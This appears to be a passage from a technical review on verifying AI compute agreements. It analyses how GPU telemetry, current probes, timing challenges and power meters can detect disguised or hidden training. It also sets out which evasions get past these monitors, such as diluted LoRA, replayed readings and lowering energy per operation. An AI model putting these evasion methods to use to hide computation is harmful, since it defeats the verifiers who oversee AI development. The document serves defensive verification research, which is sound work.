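The simplest way to find out what the extra readings contribute is an ablation, which means removing some of them, retraining the detector and seeing what it misses. Rahman and Tajdari report no ablation of the nine readings, so their study does not show whether nine work better than power alone. Some of their other results provide indirect evidence.

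On the same data, a random forest reached 98.2% accuracy and logistic regression, which adds up the features with a weight for each, reached 89.8%. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the gap to interactions between features, such as variation in power together with the growth of memory use. If they are right, the readings reveal more together than separately. However, a forest can also learn a complicated pattern in a single reading, such as medium variation in power being suspicious while low and high variation are not. Logistic regression can't do this without extra features, so some or all of the gap could come from readings that the forest uses separately.

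The third round also provides weak evidence that combining signals helps. After disguises that mixed training with inference had fooled the detector about half the time, Rahman and Tajdari added two features: the total energy used so far and the correlation between power and memory use, which the detector can compute only because it reads both. Detection of held-out disguises from that round then reached 87–100%. But they also retrained the detector on new disguises at the same time, so the improvement could come from the new examples, the energy feature, the correlation or all three.

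They also ranked the features by importance in a second type of classifier. This ranking can't replace an ablation either, because it only shows which features a detector relies on when all are available. If two readings carry the same information, a detector may rely heavily on one and still do equally well without it.

The recordings include all nine readings for every run, so anyone with the data could train one detector on power alone, another on memory alone and a third on everything, then compare them at the same false-alarm rate. That would show how much combining the readings helps against these 20 families, but not how well each detector would work against a disguise designed to evade it.

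### The claim about traffic between chips

The study's most encouraging results are for training on several GPUs at once. The detector caught at least 99.6% of each of the four multi-GPU families when that family was held out. Rahman and Tajdari explain that such training has to move data between chips, which gives the evader more signals to disguise. They write that the detector learned to recognize this traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs in the same server.

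This would be a first success for network traffic as a monitoring signal, but it doesn't match their list of nine readings. The list includes data flow over PCIe, the link between a GPU and its host computer, but not NVLink. Rahman and Tajdari later name NVLink throughput among the measurements that a future monitor could add. The detector therefore can't have read NVLink traffic directly. It may have picked up side effects, such as lower power and utilization while GPUs wait for each other, or related PCIe activity. Either would be useful to a verifier, but it would be evidence about the chip's readings, not about a network tap.

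The data give some support to the idea that training is harder to disguise on several GPUs than on one. The original detector, which was not trained on disguised workloads, caught 52–60% of training diluted with inference on one GPU. On several GPUs it caught 87–94%, or 72% when the GPUs also staggered their communication. The two sets of runs may differ in other ways, such as the hardware, so the number of GPUs may not explain the gap.

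The 99.6% also came from a fairly easy test. The four multi-GPU families are variations on two ideas, so the detector's training data always included families closely related to the held-out one. Before retraining, it caught 71–100%. The two round-5 families, the only ones designed from the detector's internals, were not multi-GPU disguises. All the work fit on a single machine. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many servers to be just as distinctive because it requires communication between them, but they have not tested that.

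### Estimating the amount of training from three signals

The second experiment is much smaller, but it did remove signals. It tried to estimate how much computation a training run uses, since many proposed agreements set their limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. It ran on two NVIDIA V100s, an older data-center GPU, connected by NVLink. The estimator used each GPU's reported power, its memory activity and the number of bytes sent over NVLink, so traffic between chips was one of the inputs here.

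The basic estimator subtracts the energy that went into anything other than arithmetic, and divides the rest by the energy that one unit of arithmetic takes:

$$\text{computation} = \frac{E - aM - bN - P_0 t}{c}$$

$E$ is the energy used above the idle level, $M$ the data moved in and out of memory, $N$ the data sent over NVLink and $t$ the duration. The experimenter fitted the constants $a$, $b$, $P_0$ and $c$ on training runs with a known amount of computation. The runs covered 88 configurations of model size, batch size and similar settings, with ten runs of each. For each of 200 random splits, the experimenter fitted the constants on two-thirds of the configurations and tested them on the remaining third.

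| Estimator | Median error on ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Power, memory activity and NVLink traffic | 15.1% |
| Power and memory activity | 15.1% |
| Power alone | 12.9% |
| Neural network using all three signals | 10.4% |

Removing NVLink traffic made no difference, and removing memory activity as well made the estimate slightly better. The two signals probably didn't help because the experimenter kept only configurations that used both GPUs at least 80% of the time. Power was already a good measure of the work in those configurations, and the other signals likely rose and fell with it. Fitting constants to signals that add little new information can make an estimate worse on new runs.

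The neural network had the lowest error, but the experiment does not show whether using all three signals was the reason. The network used more signals than the power-only estimator and could also learn more complicated relationships. Testing a neural network on power alone would have separated these two effects, but the experiment did not include one.

Combining signals should help most when an evader has altered one of them so that it no longer agrees with the others, which does not happen in ordinary runs. The experimenter therefore tested the three-signal, power-only and neural-network estimators, unchanged, on training disguised in ways that at most doubled the GPU time. The most effective family of disguises used unusually large batches and raised the median error to about 25%. In the worst single case, the estimate was 41% below the actual amount of computation. An operator who could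 maintain that error for a whole run could exceed a limit by almost 70% and still appear to comply, since $1/0.59 \approx 1.69$.

The neural network was the most accurate of the three on ordinary training, but it was also the easiest to mislead, and its error rose by 36%. A flexible estimator closely fits the relationships in its calibration data, which may not hold in unfamiliar conditions. Verifiers who choose a monitor by its accuracy on ordinary work may therefore choose one that is easy to mislead. The network's flexibility could be the cause, so the result isn't evidence against using several signals. Other disguises had little effect. Limiting the GPUs' power left the error within its normal range. Pauses caused the monitoring software to count one job as four but did not affect the estimator's arithmetic.

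Every workload in the experiment was training, so it doesn't show whether these signals separate training from inference. One person designed both the estimator and the disguises. That person changed one setting at a time and used the same settings against all three estimators, so nobody adapted a disguise to the combined signals. The runs also used random text, so they don't show whether the altered settings would still train a useful model. If they would not, the disguise that worked best might be impractical.

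### What one signal can do alone

A combined monitor has to be compared with the best single channel, and recent work has improved what a single channel can detect. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper, uses only the power readings of a single GPU. Its detector learned the pattern of Llama training runs and measured how far other workloads were from it. Training Qwen, a different family of language models, was close to that pattern. Inference and training an image classifier were further away, while BERT, an older type of language model, fell near the boundary. The tests covered ordinary workloads, so they show that one signal can be enough when nobody is hiding anything, much as Gargiulo and Kulp found with a probe.

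*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of training or of disguises. The operator declares what a GPU does, the verifier records the current the GPU draws during that permitted work, and the detector flags current that differs from that record. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five families of disguise. Running continuously, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

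These results come from one small model of 168 million parameters and three kinds of declared work (two types of inference, and idling). A busy inference service would vary far more and could set off more alarms. Kimpson also did not test an evader who adjusts the disguise to the detector. The result also makes the value of fusion hard to demonstrate, because a test in which a single probe catches every disguise can't show whether a second channel helps. Showing that would require disguises strong enough to defeat the probe.

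One of the failures Kimpson found might provide such a test. If the operator secretly trains while the verifier is recording the permitted work, the detector can learn to treat training as normal. It then misses hidden training without raising any false alarms that would reveal the problem. A second channel might expose the training during the recording, although nobody has tried this.

On diluted LoRA, the nine slow readings scored 42.6% and the single fast probe scored 48–88%, which rose to at least 98% when Gargiulo and Kulp added a test for a power dip. The probe's much higher sampling rate may make the disguise harder, but the results are not directly comparable because the two evaders were not equally capable. The 42.6% comes from disguises designed around the detector's internals, while Gargiulo and Kulp used a fixed disguise and then built the additional test specifically to catch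 it. An evader who knew about that test might well do better.

### The comparison that nobody has made

| Test | Signals the detector used | Disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine on-chip readings | 20 families, two designed from the detector's internals |
| Experiment on two V100s | On-chip power, memory activity and NVLink traffic | Five families, designed with general knowledge of the estimator |
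| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, from the verifier's probe | Four fixed families |
| Kimpson | Current, from the verifier's probe | Five fixed families |
| *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* | Power of one GPU | None |

None of these tests combined sensors with different owners. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed for a whole facility uses only simulated power-meter readings. Rahman and Tajdari had a wall-socket meter on their desktop computer, but they used it to check the chip's power sensor and did not give its readings to the detector. Gargiulo and Kulp mention combining their probe with other sensors only as a possibility.

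Manifund's project page *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a test rig that Robi Rahman plans to build with six consumer GPUs, a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a current probe. The rig would use external sensors because an operator could forge the chip's own readings. It could produce the first recordings of the same disguised runs on several independent instruments. However, its equipment list includes no network tap, and results from consumer GPUs may not apply to data centers. In the earlier study, detectors trained on a single consumer GPU often fell below 50% accuracy on data-center GPUs.

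*Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* (2026) proposes that publicly funded computing clusters publish labeled telemetry from their AI work, and later add network taps and power and electromagnetic measurements. One candidate is Alps, a Swiss system with more than 10,000 GPUs that researchers have used to train an open model. The published telemetry would show what ordinary training and inference look like on a large cluster, which the small experiments can't. The participants would be volunteers with no reason to disguise their work, so someone would still have to produce disguised runs.

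To measure how much combining the signals helps, researchers would need to record the same permitted and disguised runs with a power meter, a network tap and the chips' counters, using synchronized clocks. They could then build one detector for each channel and one that combines all three, and set them all to the same false-alarm rate. A separate team would have to try to evade each detector, with equal time and equal knowledge of its target. Testing all the detectors on one fixed set of disguises would favor the combined detector, because a disguise designed only to fool the chips' counters may be obvious in the power readings, and an evader who expected a power meter would design a different one.

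A useful test would compare the cost of disguise, $C(p)$, across detectors. If $C(p)$ is about the same for the combined detector as for the best single channel, the extra channels have mainly improved detection of evaders who did not know about them.

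## What makes two channels independent

The calculation in which three channels together missed only 0.1% of disguised runs assumed that the channels fail independently. Proposals for layered monitoring often call their layers independent without saying in what sense, and three senses matter here. Two channels have independent noise if a random error in one gives no information about the error in the other. They have independent trust if tampering with one does not affect the other. They have independent failure if a disguise that gets past one channel is no more likely to get past the second than a disguise that the first channel catches.

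Multiplying the miss rates of separate channels gives their combined miss rate only if the channels fail independently. Suppose a verifier clamps three current meters around the same cable, each from a different manufacturer and in its own sealed box. Their random errors are unrelated, and an operator would have to break into every box to tamper with them all. But the meters measure the same current, so a disguise that makes the current resemble inference gets past all three, and their combined miss rate is roughly that of one meter.

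An operator can also evade detection by forging the readings. If one act of tampering affects every channel, they all fail together, however differently they respond to disguises. When an operator might tamper, independent trust is therefore necessary for channels to fail independently, but it isn't sufficient, because they may still share another weakness.

### Two sensors, one load

The wall-socket meter and the GPU's own power sensor on Rahman and Tajdari's desktop computer have different makers and sit in different places, so their random errors are probably independent. Over 13 undisguised workloads, their readings still had a correlation of 0.895, because both followed the GPU's load.

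Averaging four sensors whose errors are unrelated and equally large cuts the random error in half, which lets a verifier see fainter traces. But averaging power sensors doesn't remove a disguise that changes the power the chip draws, because every sensor accurately records the changed power.

### Nine measurements with one point of trust

The nine on-chip readings measure different things, such as memory, clock speed and temperature, but all of them reach the verifier through one NVIDIA software library. Whether this matters depends on what the evader controls. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud customer, who controls only the programs running on a rented machine, from an operator who owns the machine and controls all of its software. If the evader is a customer, the cloud company can read the counters itself. An owner could return invented values or, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, replay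 the readings from an earlier permitted job. Forging nine readings is then barely harder than forging one. Comparing the nine wouldn't expose a replay, since readings recorded together from a real job are consistent with each other.

Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results conditional on three protections. The hardware has to protect the readings on their way from the sensors to the monitoring program. The chip has to sign the readings with a key stored in hardware and include a fresh random number so that nobody can reuse old readings. The machine has to confirm at startup that it is running the genuine monitoring program. A verifier could trust all nine readings if these protections are in place, but none of them if any one protection is missing, so the nine counters are one channel for the purpose of trust.

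Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, investigate what a verifier could still learn without such protections. They consider four settings that differ in which parts of the system the verifier can trust, and concentrate on the hardest, in which it can trust neither the host computer nor the GPU. Their verifier sends the GPU a task containing a fresh random number, checks the answer and times the response, rather than asking the GPU for a reading.

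Some of the tasks are puzzles that keep a particular part of the chip busy. One searches for a number with a certain mathematical property, which loads memory. Another multiplies large matrices on the tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. A third is a chain of calculations that the chip must do in order. If the chip is also doing other work, the two jobs compete and the answer arrives later. When Monfared and colleagues ran language models on the same GPU as the search and matrix puzzles, the answers arrived later, and larger models delayed them more.

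The other task tests memory. The verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with random data that the operator can't compress, then, at unpredictable times, requests a calculation that has to read those data. If the data are still in the GPU's own memory, the answer comes quickly. If the operator has moved them to the host computer to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch them over a slower link. With 60 GB of test data on an H100, a data-center GPU, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which is detectable without sophisticated statistics. A language model with 72 billion parameters didn't fit beside the test data and pushed some of them out, which visibly delayed the answer.

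Both kinds of task stay informative when the operator controls the host and the GPU, because they rely on when a correct answer arrives, not on a number reported by the operator's software. They therefore provide an independent check on the counters. If the memory counter shows a nearly empty GPU but the test data have been pushed out, either the counter or the test is wrong.

The tests detect that the chip is busy or its memory is full. The competing work in these tests was inference, but training would also compete for the chip, so a late answer can't distinguish the two. Monfared and colleagues give no false-alarm or miss rates and leave adaptive evaders to future work. Their optional hardware fingerprint identifies the model of GPU that answered, but not the individual chip. The tests also burden honest operators. Running puzzles continuously uses power and slows permitted work, while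 the memory test barely slows anything but occupies memory that a large model might need for inference.

Even if the memory test can be trusted independently of the counters, it may still miss the disguises that get past them. LoRA needs to store gradients and optimizer averages only for the small set of weights it adds, so it leaves more room for the verifier's data than full training does and is probably harder to notice in this test too.

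The external sensors in the rig proposed on Manifund include a current probe, a magnetic sensor and a thermal camera. Their random errors should be largely unrelated, but all three respond to the electricity the chip uses. The probe measures it directly, while the other two detect the field or heat it produces. A disguise that reshapes the power draw therefore changes the input to all three.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

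Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. To make critical systems safer, they had separate teams write the same program, ran the versions side by side and accepted the majority's output. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

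Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random cases. Each version succeeded on more than 99% of the cases, and six never failed. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 126 cases in which two or more failed. There were 1,255, and eight versions failed together in two of those cases.

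Versions from different universities also failed together, so local teaching can't explain all the common failures. Some came from parts of the problem that were easy to get wrong. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but that angle may be 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot one of these possibilities. This error made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

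Some advocates of the technique criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. They had studied one application and concluded that multi-version systems may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that multiple versions are useless.

In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) explain how programs written separately can fail together. In a model that goes back to Eckhardt and Lee, every input has a difficulty, roughly the chance that a programmer will have handled it wrongly. Even if two versions fail independently on any given input, when the first fails on an input of unknown difficulty, that input is probably a difficult one, so the second is more likely to fail too. Failures are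 therefore independent across inputs only if all inputs are equally difficult.

In monitoring, the disguise is the input each channel has to handle, so two channels can miss the same disguises even if they have separate sensors and owners.

The same theory allows for a better outcome. Littlewood and Miller (1989) studied software versions whose developers had to use different methods, and showed that different design decisions are likely to produce different failures. They found an optimal way to allocate this diversity for certain systems that need only one of several versions to work. A monitor that acts on any alarm is the counterpart of such a system. They found no comparably simple rule for systems that need two out of three versions to work, which suggests that a verifier who waits for a second alarm will find it harder to choose channels well.

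Littlewood and colleagues applied the theory to two ways of finding faults in one program, a case closer to two channels monitoring one chip. They used data from an experiment in which participants looked for faults in two simulated railway-signaling programs, each with eight planted faults. Of the participants whose results counted, 27 read the code and 36 ran tests.

| Program | Missed by reading | Missed by testing | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both, calculated fault by fault |
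|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 19.4% | 19.9% |
| 2 | 44.0% | 49.3% | 21.7% | 17.9% |

The two methods did about equally well on both programs when used alone, but on Program 2 each tended to catch faults that the other missed. For example, testers missed one fault 94% of the time, while readers missed it only 15% of the time. On Program 1, the methods' misses overlapped slightly more than independence predicts. The rates at which both methods would miss a fault had to be calculated, because each participant used only one method. Eight faults per program is also a small sample.

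Even on Program 1, combining the methods was better than repeating the more effective one. Two readings would leave 23.5% of the faults undetected, compared with 19.9% for a reading and a test. So a verifier shouldn't reject a second channel just because it shares some weaknesses with the first. The second channel may still detect more than another sensor of the same kind would, though less than you would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

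### A disguise that is hard to detect on both channels

Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment comes closest to testing this on AI chips. Their current probe, clamped around the supply cables of one H200, belongs to the verifier. If the verifier can keep the probe and its connection secure, an operator can't alter the readings through the GPU's software and has to change the computation itself. Gargiulo and Kulp think that keeping them secure would probably require a continuous presence on site. The probe's noise is independent of the counters' noise, and trusting the probe largely doesn't depend on trusting the counters. It is still unclear whether the two fail on different disguises.

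The experiment used 930 five-second samples of undisguised work. The samples came from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and from 25 other workloads. The detector used the rhythm and frequencies of the current, not its level. On language models it had not been trained on, it sorted samples into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

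Another 680 samples contained training disguised in four ways: dividing up the weight update, throttling the work, mixing inference into ordinary training, and mixing inference into LoRA training. The table shows detection rates as 95% intervals based on the variation among the 17 models. It shows throughput losses as ranges over four models, relative to ordinary training of all the weights.

| Disguise | Detected, no disguises in training data | Detected, other three disguises in training data | Throughput cost |
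|---|---|---|---|
| Divided weight update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

Diluted LoRA was the most successful disguise against the counters, which detected 42.6% of it, and also against the probe before Gargiulo and Kulp added their rule. The two channels share this worst case even though they have different owners, measure at very different rates and use different features.

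Average miss rates can understate how often an evader gets past both channels if both are weak against the same disguise. Taking the middle of each range, the counters and the probe without the added rule each missed about 8% of held-out disguises on average. Multiplying these rates gives a joint miss rate of about 0.6%. But an evader who chose diluted LoRA would get past the counters 57% of the time and past the probe 12–52% of the time. Even if the two channels failed independently on each diluted LoRA run, both would miss 7–30% of such runs. This is a rough estimate because it combines two experiments with different evaders.

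The channels don't share every weakness. The counters also often missed training at low utilization. The closest disguise in the probe's tests was throttling, and the detector caught every case of it after training on the other disguises. Throttling and low-utilization training may differ in important ways, but the probe might well catch the training that the counters miss.

### The reason for the shared weakness

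A likely explanation is that a smaller update leaves less trace in every channel. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings of diluted LoRA, the update took up about 50 milliseconds of each five-second recording. Their detector calculated its features over the whole recording, so such a brief event hardly changed them. Rahman and Tajdari similarly explain their own result by saying that LoRA and heavy dilution together reduce the training signature nearly to the level of noise.

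If the size of the update is the cause, a network tap could have the same weakness. In the earlier example of eight chips training a model with 7 billion parameters, each chip sent 24.5 GB per step to average the gradients. If the chips trained only an add-on 1% as large as the model, they would exchange gradients only for the add-on, and each would send about 0.25 GB per step. Dilution would spread those exchanges further apart. No experiment has measured this effect, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that a third channel would detect what the other two miss.

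The design of the detectors may also contribute to the shared weakness. Both experiments used a two-stage random forest with features calculated over a whole window, which suits lasting patterns but not events that end within a twentieth of a second. If this choice is part of the cause, the verifier could fix it without adding a channel.

Gargiulo and Kulp's added rule supports that explanation, at least for the probe. The rule looks for the deepest dip in the current anywhere in the recording and measures it as

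$$\text{depth} = 1 - \frac{\text{lowest 20-millisecond average of the current}}{\text{median current}}$$

The rule reclassifies a recording from inference to training if the dip is deep enough and more than half of its signal power lies below 10 kHz. The frequency check excludes pauses in which the chip is merely idle. When the detector had trained on the other three disguises, the depth threshold was 0.32, and diluted LoRA typically reached about 0.68. Detection rose to at least 98%, so the recordings already contained the trace.

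The same rule would probably not work on the counters. If an update takes 1% of the time, only about one reading in a hundred falls within it, and a 30-second window at one reading a second contains only 30 readings. But the probe doesn't need 10 million readings a second to have an advantage. Its accuracy on undisguised work was still 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the rate to 38,000 readings a second. A faster on-chip counter might therefore recover some of the missing evidence, though it would have the same problem of trust.

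With the rule, the channels together would miss only about 1% of diluted LoRA, again assuming that they fail independently on each run. But the evader in these tests did not know about the rule. A state that had inspected the detector, as *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* expects, would know exactly which dip it looks for. To get under the threshold, an evader would have to make a typical dip less than half as deep. Nobody has measured whether that is possible or how much further it would slow training.

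Two features of the recordings also made the task easier. First, every recording of undisguised training contained at least one complete update, but a real run with longer steps could produce five-second windows with none. Second, the inference recordings included only prompt processing (prefill), with no decode phase. A busy server that alternates between prefill and decode draws power less evenly, and some of the dips might resemble an update.

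The slowdown caused by the disguise is more encouraging for verifiers. Diluted LoRA reduced training speed by 62–69% on three of the four models with published figures and by 34% on GPT-OSS 20B, the largest. The added inference causes this slowdown, since LoRA alone is usually faster than training all the weights. The figures also exclude the learning lost by training only an add-on. An evader with a commercial deadline might find this too expensive, but *Whitebox evasion* points out that one with other motives could accept the expense and delay.

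### Choosing channels by what they detect

If the shared weakness comes from small updates, a verifier should choose channels by the part of the training step each depends on, not only by sensor type or owner. The optimizer update and the gradient exchange both shrink when fewer parameters are trained. The backward pass shrinks much less, because LoRA still has to carry the error back through the model's layers to reach its adapters. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the forward pass, backward pass and update have different frequency patterns, most clearly below 200 Hz, although the update stands out most. A detector built around the backward pass might therefore have different weaknesses from one built around the update, even if both used the same probe. Dilution would still make backward passes less frequent, but only by slowing the training.

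Showing that two channels fail independently would take far more testing than finding a weakness they share. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to accept it as an axiom. A verifier can tolerate far more failures than an aircraft can, so it needs fewer trials. A tester would need about 3,000 independent trials without a joint miss to show with 95% confidence that two channels jointly miss at most 0.1% of disguised runs.

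Computing time for 3,000 short runs is affordable, but finding enough different disguises is harder. Repeating one disguise on many models mostly measures the same difficulty again. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families, and Gargiulo and Kulp's 680 recordings contain four disguises.

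## What a second measurement adds to a power meter

A second channel may catch evasion that the first misses. It can also reduce uncertainty that the first leaves, even if it could never expose an evader alone. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the clearest calculation of this second benefit. The same team designed the detector for facility power, but this paper covers how much computation a chip did, not what kind, so its results can't be used to distinguish training from inference. The amount matters when a rule is based on the number of operations. For example, a US executive order temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

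The calculation tests a proposal that Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The operator declares its work, the verifier estimates the total computation from sensors such as power meters, and the declared work should account for nearly all of that total. Baker and colleagues would also re-run samples of the declared work, because a meter can't show that it took place. They concede that the estimate would be imprecise, and think the approach suits agreements that can tolerate a fairly small undeclared share. It was not known how large a share a power meter could miss.

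### Why one power reading fits many workloads

A chip's power draw is roughly

$$P = rF + P_0$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ the energy each operation takes, and $P_0$ the overhead, such as idle power and cooling. The meter records only $P$. Suppose it shows that a chip used 100 joules beyond its overhead. If each operation took 2 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), the chip did 50 trillion operations. At 1 pJ, it did 100 trillion.

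The operator has a lot of control over $r$. A chip uses energy mainly when its transistors switch, and a calculation with 32-bit numbers switches more of them than one with 8-bit numbers. Switching also depends on the data, since a multiplier that receives one zero after another barely switches. Fetching data from more distant memory adds switching. The energy of each switch grows with the square of the supply voltage, and chips lower that voltage when they slow their clocks.

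Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects on an NVIDIA A100, an older data-center GPU, by multiplying matrices in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use.

| What the operator can vary | Highest cost per operation divided by lowest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | Measured |
| Data values | 1.88 | Measured |
| Memory use | 1.04 | Measured |
| Voltage | About 1.5 | Assumed, from typical voltage ranges |

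Across all 60 combinations, an operation took between 0.786 and 19.5 pJ. A verifier who knows only the energy used therefore can't tell a given amount of computation from 25 times as much.

Other experiments confirm that data values alone can change power draw considerably. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews several, including one in which an A100 drew 67% more power multiplying random numbers than multiplying fixed ones, although it ran about 4% slower. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that the random numbers caused more bits to flip between clock cycles.

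A second measurement helps most when it covers something that the verifier doesn't already know and that greatly changes the energy per operation. Memory use hardly changes the energy per operation for arithmetic-heavy work like this, which may help explain why adding memory activity to power did not improve estimates of computation in the earlier experiment on two V100s. Memory use could matter more for work that spends most of its time fetching data.

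### How much computation can hide

The calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the meter and that the declared work ran in full, in the declared 16-bit format. Other checks would have to confirm that the work ran in full and in that format. Let $C_{\text{dec}}$ be the number of declared operations, and $C_{\max}$ the number the chip could complete in the same period at its published top speed for 16-bit work. The declared work uses a share $h = C_{\text{dec}}/C_{\max}$ of the chip's capacity. The bound $\beta(h)$ is the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter can't rule out, in units of $C_{\max}$.

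Hidden work adds energy, so the verifier can object only if the total is too high for honest work. But honest work may be expensive. Its operations could cost as much as $r_{\text{hi}}$ each, and the overhead could be at its highest, so the verifier has to accept any total up to that level. An evader can instead run the declared work at the lowest cost, $r_{\text{lo}}$, keep the overhead low, and spend the energy saved on hidden operations that cost $r_{\text{cov}}$ each:

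$$C_{\text{hidden}} \le \frac{(r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}})\,C_{\text{dec}} + \Delta P_0\,T}{r_{\text{cov}}}$$

Here $\Delta P_0$ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead, and $T$ is the length of the period. Dividing by $C_{\max}$ turns the right-hand side into $s \cdot h + b$, with

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{cov}}}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta P_0\,T}{r_{\text{cov}}\,C_{\max}}$$

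The slope $s$ shows how much cover each unit of declared work provides, and $b$ is the cover that comes from uncertain overhead.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share $h$ of the period, which leaves $1-h$. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs $\gamma$ times as fast as the declared one, it can complete at most $(1-h)\gamma$ machine capacities in that time. Since both limits apply,

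$$\beta(h) = \min\,[\,s \cdot h + b,\; (1-h)\,\gamma\,]$$

More declared work provides more cover for undeclared work but leaves less time for it. The worst case for the verifier is the amount of declared work at which the limits set by cover and by time are equal.

On the A100, each 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ. Idle power ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold chip to 96.2 watts just after heavy work, a spread that Kimpson and colleagues widened to 41.2 watts to allow for measurement error. To estimate the energy used by hidden operations, they added increasing amounts of 8-bit multiplication to a fixed amount of declared work and measured the rise in energy. They use the lower end of the estimate, 0.51 pJ per operation. This is less than the total energy divided by the total number of operations, because it excludes overhead that the chip would incur without the hidden work.

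The A100's published top speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and twice that for 8-bit ones, so $\gamma = 2$. The other two values are

$$s = \frac{2.19 - 1.10}{0.51} \approx 2.14, \qquad b = \frac{41.2}{0.51 \times 312} \approx 0.26$$

(the trillions and trillionths cancel). The two limits are equal when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. At that point the energy limit is $2.14 \times 0.42 + 0.26 \approx 1.16$, and the time limit is $0.58 \times 2 = 1.16$. So a verifier who has a perfect meter and knows the number format of the declared work can't rule out hidden operations amounting to 1.16 times what the whole machine could do in 16-bit format. The figure can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run faster.

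A lower figure may be more realistic for hidden training, because Kimpson and colleagues don't consider 8-bit integers a practical format for training a frontier model. If the hidden work also has to use a 16-bit format, the worst case falls to 0.66. That assumption is less safe on newer chips, which support 8-bit floating-point formats that some developers use for training.

### A test with matched energy

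The 1.16 is an upper limit. It assumes the lowest energy use for both declared and hidden work, as well as the lowest overhead, and one real run may not be able to achieve all three. To see how much a real run could hide, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. The honest run did its declared work on data that took a lot of energy to process, then sat idle. The cheating run did the same number of declared operations on data that took less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. The cheating run passed if it used no more energy than the honest run, allowing for normal variation.

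The cheating runs hid 0.19, 0.29 and 0.41 machine capacities when the declared work used 10%, 15% and 21.6% of capacity. At 21.6%, the formula allows up to 0.72. On this chip and with this much information, the most an evader could hide in the worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 machine capacities.

The test fell short of the formula partly because the cheating run ran out of time. Real programs don't reach the chip's published top speed, and once the declared work used more than about 24% of capacity, the cheating run no longer fitted into ten seconds. Excluding those cases would lower the upper limit to about 0.77. Kimpson and colleagues don't offer this as a bound, since a better programmer could fit in more work. But the result suggests that checking both the duration and the energy of declared work would constrain an evader more than checking energy alone. Baker and colleagues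 also count declared work that runs unnecessarily slowly as a possible sign of hidden computation.

### Re-running the work and knowing the clock

The verifier could narrow the range of energy per operation it would accept as honest by re-running the declared work on its own chips with the original data. It would then have measured the energy used with those data values, so it would no longer have to allow for every possible set. Some uncertainty would remain because no two chips are exactly alike, though measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 pJ per operation, which reduces $s$ from 2.14 to about 0.10 and the worst case from 1.16 to 0.34. If the verifier had to use a different manufacturer's chips, they estimate a worst case of about 0.54.

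Re-running the work is useful only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chip. Each speed goes with a certain voltage, and voltage affects the energy per operation, so a verifier who re-runs the work at one speed doesn't know how much energy it used at another. If the clock speed is unknown, the worst case stays near 1, so re-running the work achieves very little.

The gain from knowing the clock alone is harder to determine. The 1.16 is supposed to describe a verifier who doesn't know the clock speed, but the A100 stayed within 3% of one speed during the measurements behind it. It therefore fits a verifier who does know the speed better. For a rough comparison, suppose that an operator who is free to slow the clock can cut the cost of declared operations by a third, in line with the assumed factor of 1.5, while the cost of hidden operations stays the same. The same formula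 then gives these worst cases:

| | Clock unknown | Clock known |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work not re-run | About 1.28 | 1.16 |
| Declared work re-run | About 1 | 0.34 |

Knowing the clock lowers the worst case by about 0.12 on its own, and re-running the work lowers it by about 0.28. Together they lower it by 0.94, more than twice the sum. The 1.28 depends on the assumption behind it, but the reason for the pattern is fairly general. When the range of energy that honest work might use is wide, the evader has spare energy and is limited mainly by time, so removing part of the spare energy makes little difference. Once both measurements have removed nearly all of it, energy becomes the tighter limit.

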